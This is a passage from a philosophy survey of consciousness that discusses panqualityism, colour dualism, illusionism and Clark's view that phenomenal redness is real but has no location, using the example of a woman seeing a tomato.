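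It is less clear that the model can explain why experience seems smooth. The red of the tomato seems continuous, but neurons are separate cells with gaps between them. In 2016 Coleman suggested that the thought that makes a sensory state conscious also smooths it out, much as we see the picture in a newspaper photograph and not the dots. A thought that represents the state could do this, but a frame cannot rearrange what it contains. It can leave things out, so perhaps the gaps go unnoticed because they are outside the frame. Because the model makes awareness incapable of error, it is also harder for Coleman to say that awareness improves on what is there.

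### All the right qualities and no awareness

Chalmers objects to panqualityism with an imaginary being that Mihálik calls a "qualitative zombie". It has the same physical structure as the woman and the same qualities in its brain, including the red, but it is not aware of any of them. An ordinary zombie lacks the red as well. The argument runs:

1. Qualitative zombies are conceivable.
2. If they are conceivable, they are possible.
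3. If they are possible, panqualityism is false, because qualities and physical structure do not guarantee consciousness.
4. So panqualityism is false.

Panqualityists usually accept step 2 because their case against ordinary physicalism needs something like it. Coleman therefore has to reject step 1. Chalmers supports step 1 by saying that awareness has its own feel, in addition to the feel of the red, and that no arrangement of working parts can explain a feel.

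Coleman denies that awareness has any feel. When he attends to his awareness of red, he finds only the red. Because we encounter colours by means of awareness, he thinks we have no reason to expect awareness to appear among them, just as we don't expect the camera to appear in every shot of a television show. On his view, we know we are aware by inferring it from the colours present to us.

Coleman also poses a dilemma for the view that awareness has a feel. That feel would either include the red or not. If it did, the woman should experience red twice, once on its own and once as part of the feel of being aware of it, but she doesn't. If it didn't, she could not tell from it that it was the feel of being aware of red. Coleman suspects that people who report such a feel are noticing something else, such as mental effort or the thought "I am aware".

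The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that awareness has its own feel, and Mihálik agrees that Chalmers should not rest his case on such a feel. But the zombie seems conceivable without one. We need only imagine that the red is in the zombie's brain, enclosed in the right structure, and that there is nothing it is like for the zombie. Coleman says he does not know what we would be imagining, because if awareness has no feel, there is none to take away. This reply seems wrong, because we are taking away the felt character of the red, which the woman has and the tomato-coloured bead does not.

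#### Strong awareness

Mihálik turns this into an argument that does not depend on the feel of awareness. He distinguishes weak awareness from strong awareness. Someone can be aware that John has a younger sister without ever having met her, or be aware of her indirectly by hearing a radio in her room. The woman's awareness of red is different, because the red is immediately and intimately present to her. Mihálik calls this strong awareness, and argues:

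1. Being aware of a quality in experience is being strongly aware of it.
2. The quotation model does not explain strong awareness.
3. So the quotation model does not explain our awareness of qualities.

Panqualityists can hardly reject step 1. They say that matter has qualities like the red we experience, and we learn something about matter from this claim only if we know that red well. If we were only weakly aware of it, we would have no good reason to believe that it cannot be a physical property.

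For step 2, Mihálik adapts Joseph Levine's objection to the quotation theory of phenomenal concepts. Levine asked how the physical presence of a state inside a thought could make the thinker aware of it. The gap between "the red is inside this structure" and "the red is present to me" looks as wide as the one panqualityists find between brain processes and redness. Rosenberg (2023) points out in *First-Order Representationalist Panqualityism* that a thought's physical machinery contains many things we are not aware of, which scientists had to discover.

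Coleman anticipated this objection in a footnote. He says that when we hear that one state contains another, we feel an almost irresistible inclination to say that the first gives awareness of the second, and that this may be as much explanation as we can expect. He adds that he was modelling acquaintance, not trying to solve the hard problem. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves panqualityism incomplete as a theory of consciousness. Panqualityists think physicalists have failed unless they can show how brain processes make redness intelligible. They should hold their own account of awareness to the same standard, which it does not meet.

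Mihálik mentions two possible solutions. The first is that each quality already has a trace of awareness, and these traces add up when matter is organised in the right way. This brings back a form of the combination problem. The second is that awareness is a new feature that simply appears in complex brains. Awareness is then no longer built from physical parts, and what it does is as hard to explain as it is on the view that the red is physical and only the awareness of it is not.

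### Putting the red back on the tomato

Rosenberg objects that Coleman puts qualities in the wrong place. A woman looking at a tomato seems to be aware of the tomato's redness, not of a patch of her own brain. A surgeon who looked into her skull would see something pinkish-grey. Coleman can answer that the surgeon is aware only of pinkish-grey in his own brain, and so does not see what colour hers is. Rosenberg grants that this reply is coherent, but it means giving up most of what we ordinarily believe about where colours are.

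He proposes a version of panqualityism on which the red is part of the tomato's inner nature, and the woman is aware of it by representing it. Her awareness is then the physical relation that Tye and other representationalists describe. Rosenberg compares experience to being in debt to an immaterial soul. Debt is an ordinary matter of agreements and payments, but nobody could have this debt unless there were an immaterial soul to owe. Likewise, seeing red is representing in the ordinary way, but what is represented is something that physicists leave out.

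During her fever, the woman represents red although no red is present, as she can on other representationalist theories. Rosenberg thinks that if his preferred account of representation is right, qualities must really have existed somewhere, because a brain state can come to represent red only through interaction with red things.

Rosenberg also thinks he can escape Mihálik's objection, because it is easier to see how representing something could make us aware of it than how containing it could. Suppose someone attaches a notice to a reel of colour film saying that the film is now showing. The projectionist would experience the colours on the reel by seeing the film on the screen, but not by reading the notice. But the example relies on a projectionist who can already see, so it does not help to explain how representing a colour makes anyone aware of it. Rosenberg accepts that he can say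 little to someone who finds both equally hard to understand.

His theory also faces the difficulties of tracking. If history determines what a brain state represents, Swampman has no experience of red. If Maxwell and Twin Maxwell track the same property of the same square, the theory must give them the same experience. The tomato raises a further problem, because surfaces with quite different chemistry can look exactly the same red. Either very different kinds of matter share one red quality, or some of those surfaces are not red.

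#### Colours beyond physics

Someone could hold that the tomato has a basic red that is not the inner nature of matter. This red would be an extra, non-physical property of the surface, and the woman would still be aware of it by ordinary representation. Byrne is a physicalist about colour, but his paper on colour and the mind–body problem makes this option worth considering. He argues that the familiar arguments against physicalism about experience reappear as arguments about colours. Mary's lessons, for example, seem to leave out what the tomato's red is like. If those arguments succeed, it may be colour, not the mind, that resists physical explanation.

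Rosenberg regards this kind of dualism about colours as a non-starter on causal grounds. The physical properties of the tomato's skin determine how it reflects light. If the red is something beyond those properties, it does not affect the light, the eye or the brain. A tracking theorist would then have to say that the woman's brain state represents the reflectance that causes it, not the red.

A defender could say that the red helps cause what the reflectance causes, just as Sophie the pigeon pecks both because the patch is scarlet and because it is red. But being scarlet is a way of being red, and it is hard to see how having a certain reflectance could be a way of having a colour that physics leaves out. Panqualityists avoid the problem because they hold that the quality underlies the tomato's physical behaviour. Cutter defended irreducible colours on objects in a 2018 paper, and Rosenberg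 thinks that view is close to his own. But Cutter's later arguments against physicalism imply that awareness is non-physical as well.

### Is this physicalism?

In a footnote, Coleman says that he would have liked to call his theory plain "physicalism", and that he uses another name only because most physicalists deny that basic matter has any qualities. Rosenberg calls colours "broadly, but not narrowly physical", meaning that they are physical on the object-based conception but not on the theory-based one. Once we know which conception is in use, the label tells us nothing more about the theory, so to that extent the dispute is about a word.

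Coleman and Smart, however, disagree about more than terminology. Coleman thinks that matter has qualities that physicists' descriptions leave out. He wants a "qualitative physics" that would explain, among other things, why pains have the effects they do. Smart denied that experiences have any non-physical features, so he would think such a physics had nothing to add.

The disagreement between property dualists and panqualityists is also substantive. If panqualityism is true, the God in Kripke's story has nothing to add after making matter with its qualities, because the woman's awareness of red comes with the arrangement of her brain. But if Mihálik is right, panqualityists have given us no reason to believe that awareness comes with the arrangement, and God may still have to add it.

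## No quality to locate: illusionism

Panqualityists and their rivals disagree about what the redness of the woman's experience consists of. Illusionists think this redness doesn't exist and her experience only seems to have it. If they are right, the task is to explain why people are so sure they have qualia, rather than how a brain produces them or how a quality and an awareness of it combine to form one.

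Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. Frankish (2016) gave it its current name in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, which compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. If someone seemed to have this power, we could accept it and revise physics, accept it and argue that it works by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists treat qualia in the first way and most physicalists in the second. Illusionists look for the trick, and Frankish calls the task of finding it the "illusion problem".

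### What is left in the kitchen

On an illusionist's account, the kitchen contains a tomato and a woman whose brain is responding to it. This complicated response registers the tomato's colour and position and affects her attention, mood and appetite. When she introspects, she can tell that the response is occurring but cannot detect its details. She therefore represents it as a simple inner redness and falsely judges that this redness exists.

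Frankish calls the physical property that normally triggers this judgement "quasi-phenomenal redness". The property is not itself reddish, just as a magnet hidden under a table is not psychokinetic.

The fever puts the woman's brain into the same state, so she makes the same judgement about herself. This time there is no tomato and no inner redness, so she is wrong about both. In the kitchen she was wrong only about the inner redness.

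The philosopher Georges Rey compares introspection to a small child's experience of a cartoon. The child takes the creatures on the screen to be real partly because her eyes do not register the separate frames. Unlike the child, we would not grow out of the illusion. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them, and Frankish thinks illusionists likewise still feel strongly inclined to say they have qualia.

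Shabasson (2024) writes in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that most philosophers think consciousness has two components, a state that feels like something and the person's awareness of that state. Illusionists accept a version of the second component but reject the first.

Pautz also says that nothing is red in the relevant sense, but he is not an illusionist, because he still believes that the woman's experience has a felt character. To explain that character, he needs an irreducible relation between her and red, whereas Frankish needs only a false representation.

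### Strong and weak illusionism

Frankish distinguishes his own view, strong illusionism, from a weaker one that many physicalists accept. Weak illusionists say that experiences have felt qualities, but that people wrongly think of them as private, impossible to put into words, intrinsic and infallibly known. On this view, the woman's experience really is reddish, and its reddishness is a physical property that she misdescribes. Strong illusionists say that her experience is not reddish. They deny qualia even in the broad sense, in which an experience's qualia are what it is like to have it.

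Frankish thinks that weak illusionism is unstable. He asks what is left of the reddishness if we take away privacy, intrinsicness and the rest. If it is whatever physical property makes people judge that their experiences are reddish, the weak illusionist believes only in quasi-phenomenal redness. If it is something that really feels reddish, she has to explain how a physical property can feel that way, which is the problem she hoped to avoid.

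A weak illusionist can reply that people are often badly wrong about things that exist. When people learned that whales were not fish, they did not conclude that there were no whales. But when people stopped believing in magic, they did conclude that there had never been any witches, although the women accused of witchcraft were real. The redness of experience is like whales if people only believe that felt qualities are private, intrinsic and so on, and like witches if that is part of what they mean by a felt quality.

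In *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (2025), Kammerer considers how illusionists should define the consciousness they deny. If they define it as something private and mysterious, their opponents can say they never believed in that. If they define it more innocently, by pointing to cases such as seeing red, denying that it exists looks absurd. Kammerer accepts the innocent definition but argues that it carries hidden commitments that make consciousness a problem for physicalists. He also advises illusionists not to redefine the word so that they can say consciousness exists.

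If he is wrong about the hidden commitments, strong and weak illusionists may agree about everything in the woman's brain and disagree only about whether to call some of it "reddish". Frankish's position can be read in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on qualia notes that he sometimes describes consciousness as being related to the world in informational and reactive ways, which suggests that he thinks it exists. But the entry concludes that overall he seems to hold the strong view, which it calls "not easy to take seriously".

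### The debunking argument

The main argument for illusionism appears in a 1996 book by Chalmers, who did not accept its conclusion. Frankish's version, applied to the woman, runs roughly as follows:

1. A full physical account of her brain would explain why she believes and says that her experience has a felt redness.
2. This account would not mention a felt redness.
3. If we can fully explain a belief by causes that have no connection with the thing believed in, the belief is no evidence that the thing exists.
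4. So the woman's belief, and what she says, are no evidence that her experience has a felt redness.

Frankish adds that it is then reasonable to regard the belief as mistaken. If every report of a flying saucer over a town turned out to have been caused by a weather balloon, we would have no reason to keep believing in the saucer.

Nobody can yet give the account step 1 describes, but many dualists expect there is one. They say a zombie would insist on the redness of its experience as firmly as the woman does. Interactionists reject step 1 because they think the redness affects her brain.

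Identity theorists reject step 2. If the redness is a pattern of firing neurons, then an account that mentions the pattern mentions the redness. The argument is therefore strongest against epiphenomenalists.

It also applies to the composite view that red is physical and only the awareness of it is non-physical, unless that awareness affects what the woman says.

Panqualityists are in a better position because they give the red in her brain a causal role. But if a different quality could have played the same role, what she says is poor evidence about which quality is there.

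Frankish's second argument also applies to physicalists. When something resists physical explanation and appears from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. Qualia fit this description, so the zombie and Mary cases support illusionism at least as well as they support dualism. The argument requires only that we could be wrong about our own qualia. Frankish thinks we could, because a quality can affect what someone thinks, remembers or says only if her brain represents it. Any representation can be inaccurate, and she cannot check this one by introspection, because introspection produced it.

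### Knowing experience directly

Chalmers answers that having a felt quality is enough to be acquainted with it. He thinks we do not infer that we have experiences from our own reports, as we might infer from other people's reports that a flying saucer exists. On his view, the woman's evidence is the redness itself, which a zombie would lack even if it said the same words.

This answer undermines the step from "her reports are no evidence" to "she has no evidence". But Frankish thinks it has serious drawbacks. The woman has to represent the redness to tell anyone about it, or even to think about it, and the representation could be wrong. So the certainty that acquaintance gives her doesn't extend to what she thinks or says about the redness.

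Chalmers has proposed that her belief about the redness contains the redness, so the belief cannot be wrong in this way. Frankish doubts that containing a thing is enough to represent it, since putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. His objection resembles Levine's objection to quotation theories. It is a good reason to require more than containment, but it does not show that acquaintance is impossible.

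Frankish also says that acquaintance seems to require non-physical qualities and perhaps a non-physical self. This claim is less convincing, because Papineau, Balog and Coleman have all tried to fit acquaintance into a physical world.

Others think we can reject illusionism without a theory of acquaintance. Chalmers does so with what he calls a "Moorean" argument, after Moore, who held that he was surer he had hands than he could be of any sceptic's premises. Similarly, people may be surer that they have experiences than they are of any argument for illusionism. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), Kammerer replies that the argument's defenders cannot give this premise the kind of support it needs.

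James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but he rejects physicalism. In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, he argues that physicalist illusionism removes any rational basis for our judgements about consciousness and undermines the basis on which we formed our picture of the physical world. An illusionist can accept the first point, since she thinks those judgements are false. She can answer the second by saying that people's eyes and brains carry reliable information about tomatoes whether or not seeing them feels like anything.

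### Is a seeming an experience?

The most common objection to illusionism is that if it seems to the woman that she is having a reddish experience, then she is having one. John Searle wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". In *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, Karak (2024) similarly objects that the supposed illusion itself seems some way to us, just as experience does.

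Frankish answers that "seems" has two meanings. If it means having an inner experience that feels reddish, the objection is correct but does not apply to illusionists, because they do not use the word that way. They mean that the woman represents herself as having a reddish experience, and this representation can be false. The objector might reply that the representation must itself feel reddish to fool her. Frankish denies this because he thinks that what it represents depends only on its causes or its role in her mind.

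This answer makes illusionism consistent but does not by itself make it believable. Someone looking at a grey wall could judge that she was having a reddish experience because a hypnotist had told her so. The woman in the kitchen seems to differ from this person in more than her judgements. Frankish agrees that the illusion involves more than judgements. He holds that it also depends on her sensory states and everything they set off in her, and he thinks that if we understood all of this, we could not clearly imagine a being that had it but lacked an inner life like ours. But he offers this as something illusionists still have to show.

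Illusionists also have to explain how anyone came to represent felt redness if nothing has ever had it. Tracking theories cannot explain this, because there was never any felt redness to track. Frankish suggests that the woman combines the general idea of a simple quality she knows directly with an ability to recognise one kind of brain state. She thinks of "this kind of felt quality", much as someone fooled at a séance might talk about "that kind of ectoplasm". This explains how she could have the idea, but it is less clear that it explains why the redness seems so vivid and specific.

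*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* uses the two meanings of "seems" to pose a dilemma for illusionists. If the seeming is an experience, illusionism is incoherent. If it is a judgement, illusionists have shown at most that the judgement is unjustified, which is the old puzzle Chalmers raised about how people can know of qualia that do not affect what they say. The paper is right about the debunking argument, because showing that the woman has no evidence for a felt redness does not show that there isn't one. To reach that conclusion, illusionists also need the claim that we should not believe in things that we have no evidence for and that do not fit the rest of science.

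### Why illusionism seems absurd

People readily accept that two lines of equal length can look unequal, but most cannot take seriously the idea that their own experience is an illusion. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer argues that this difference is not just a matter of how sure we are. He is extremely sure that he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine that he seems to have an experience of red but does not have one, he cannot form a clear idea of it. He thinks illusionists have to explain this difficulty, which he calls the "illusion meta-problem".

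His explanation is that we understand minds, including our own, by means of an inborn theory that we apply automatically and cannot easily put into words. Simplified a little, it includes these principles:

- Things can appear to people, correctly or incorrectly.
- They appear because something happens inside the person. This inner happening is an experience.
- What appears to someone is whatever the inner happening most resembles.
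- An experience of red is the inner happening that makes red appear.

This theory can explain the feverish woman's hallucination. Something inside her resembles a tomato, so a tomato appears to her even though there isn't one in the room. But the theory doesn't allow it to appear to her that she is having an experience of red when she is not. For this to happen, something inside her would have to resemble an experience of red more than anything else inside her could. Nothing resembles an experience of red as closely as an experience of red does, so she would have to be having one.

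People who think about minds in this way will find illusionism contradictory. Kammerer thinks this view of minds is false, because nothing inside anyone makes things appear by resembling them. He says we can avoid the contradiction by using "appear" to mean that someone is automatically inclined to believe something, and remains so even if she learns that it is false.

Kammerer says he is describing a possible explanation and has not gathered evidence for it, but he gives reasons to take it seriously. Philosophers since Aristotle have said that experiences resemble their objects. People's untrained ideas about physics also contain deep errors, such as the belief that a moving object keeps going because of a force inside it. The theory would also explain why people commit what Place called the phenomenological fallacy, since someone who thinks an experience of green resembles green things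 will expect to find something green in the mind.

None of this shows whether illusionism is true. As Kammerer allows, people who really have qualia could have the same inborn theory. Realists also have a simpler explanation of why we cannot imagine seeming to have an experience without having one, which is that it is impossible. If Kammerer's account is correct, the apparent absurdity of illusionism is not decisive evidence against it.

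Kammerer develops his case further in *House of Mirrors* (2026), which its publisher says introduces a new framework, "Meta-Cartesianism", to explain why this illusion is so hard to escape. The book also considers what illusionism would mean for ethics. This is disputed, since many people think that pain matters morally because of how it feels. Balog argues in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) that illusionism is false and that it undermines the moral concerns of the people who accept it. Frankish (2024) agrees that supporters of illusionism should be cautious if it has troubling implications, but notes that troubling views can be true.

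### Clark: the red is real but nowhere

Thomas Clark agrees with illusionists that we will never find the redness in the woman's brain, or anywhere else in the physical world. But in *Locating Consciousness* (2019), he concludes that the redness is real and has no location.

Clark starts from an example of Dennett's. If someone stares at a picture of an American flag with green stripes and then looks away, she seems to see a red stripe. Dennett says there is no red stripe in the room or in her brain, and nothing has the property red. There is only a representation with the content "red". Clark accepts this and says that the content is the quality. If something appears qualitative in experience, he argues, the appearance is itself qualitative, and a theory of consciousness has to explain it.

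Clark thinks there is a general reason why we cannot find this content among physical things. We use numbers and concepts to represent the world, so we should not expect to find them as objects in it. When we count cats, we do not find the numbers among the cats, and a road has cars on it but not the concept of a car. Clark thinks the same is true of felt red. When the woman looks at the tomato, red is part of the medium in which she represents it. The tomato has a mass and a chemical composition, and she represents it as red, but the felt red is neither on the tomato nor in her head.

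He also argues, against identity theorists, that a pain cannot be a brain state because brain states are open to public inspection and pains are private. This argument is weak because an identity theorist can reply that although a surgeon observes the woman's brain state, only she is in it. That explains why only she feels the pain, even if the pain is that brain state.

The comparison with numbers is more interesting, but the two are not closely alike. Unlike the number seven, the woman's redness began when she looked at the tomato and will end when she closes her eyes. Sinhababu would say that anything that exists in time has a place. Being part of how we represent the world also does not make something felt, since nobody feels anything just because a concept or a number has a role in her thinking.

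Clark suggests that Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, may partly explain why the woman cannot break red down into anything simpler. A system that represented all of its own representations would have to represent those further representations too, and so on without end. It has to stop somewhere, and the representations at which it stops will seem to it to have no parts. But Dennett explains the apparent simplicity of qualia in a similar way and thinks nothing qualitative is left over. The explanation fits both views, so it gives no reason to prefer Clark's.

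Conscious Entities' *Not Objectifiable*, a review of a draft, raises two further problems. If the redness is real but not in the physical world, it seems to belong to another world, which sounds like dualism. It also has no effect on what the woman does, although we would expect the way she represents the tomato to guide her hand. Clark replied that he was not proposing a second substance, and that the physical side of a representation, such as a network of neurons, moves the hand. The woman can truthfully say that she reached because the tomato looked delicious, and a scientist can truthfully explain the same movement by her neurons. Clark thinks these explanations are parallel and the things they mention do not act on each other.

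This makes Clark vulnerable to the debunking argument, so he needs something like Chalmers's acquaintance to explain how the woman knows about the redness.

Clark gives a new answer to the question of where the redness is. If he is right, neuroscientists who fail to find it in the brain have not overlooked anything. But he leaves open why some representations are felt and others are not. He hopes that certain kinds of representation will turn out to entail experience, and admits that nobody can yet say how. If they do, his view is a loose form of physicalism, but if only a law of nature links representation to experience, the view is hard to distinguish from property dualism.
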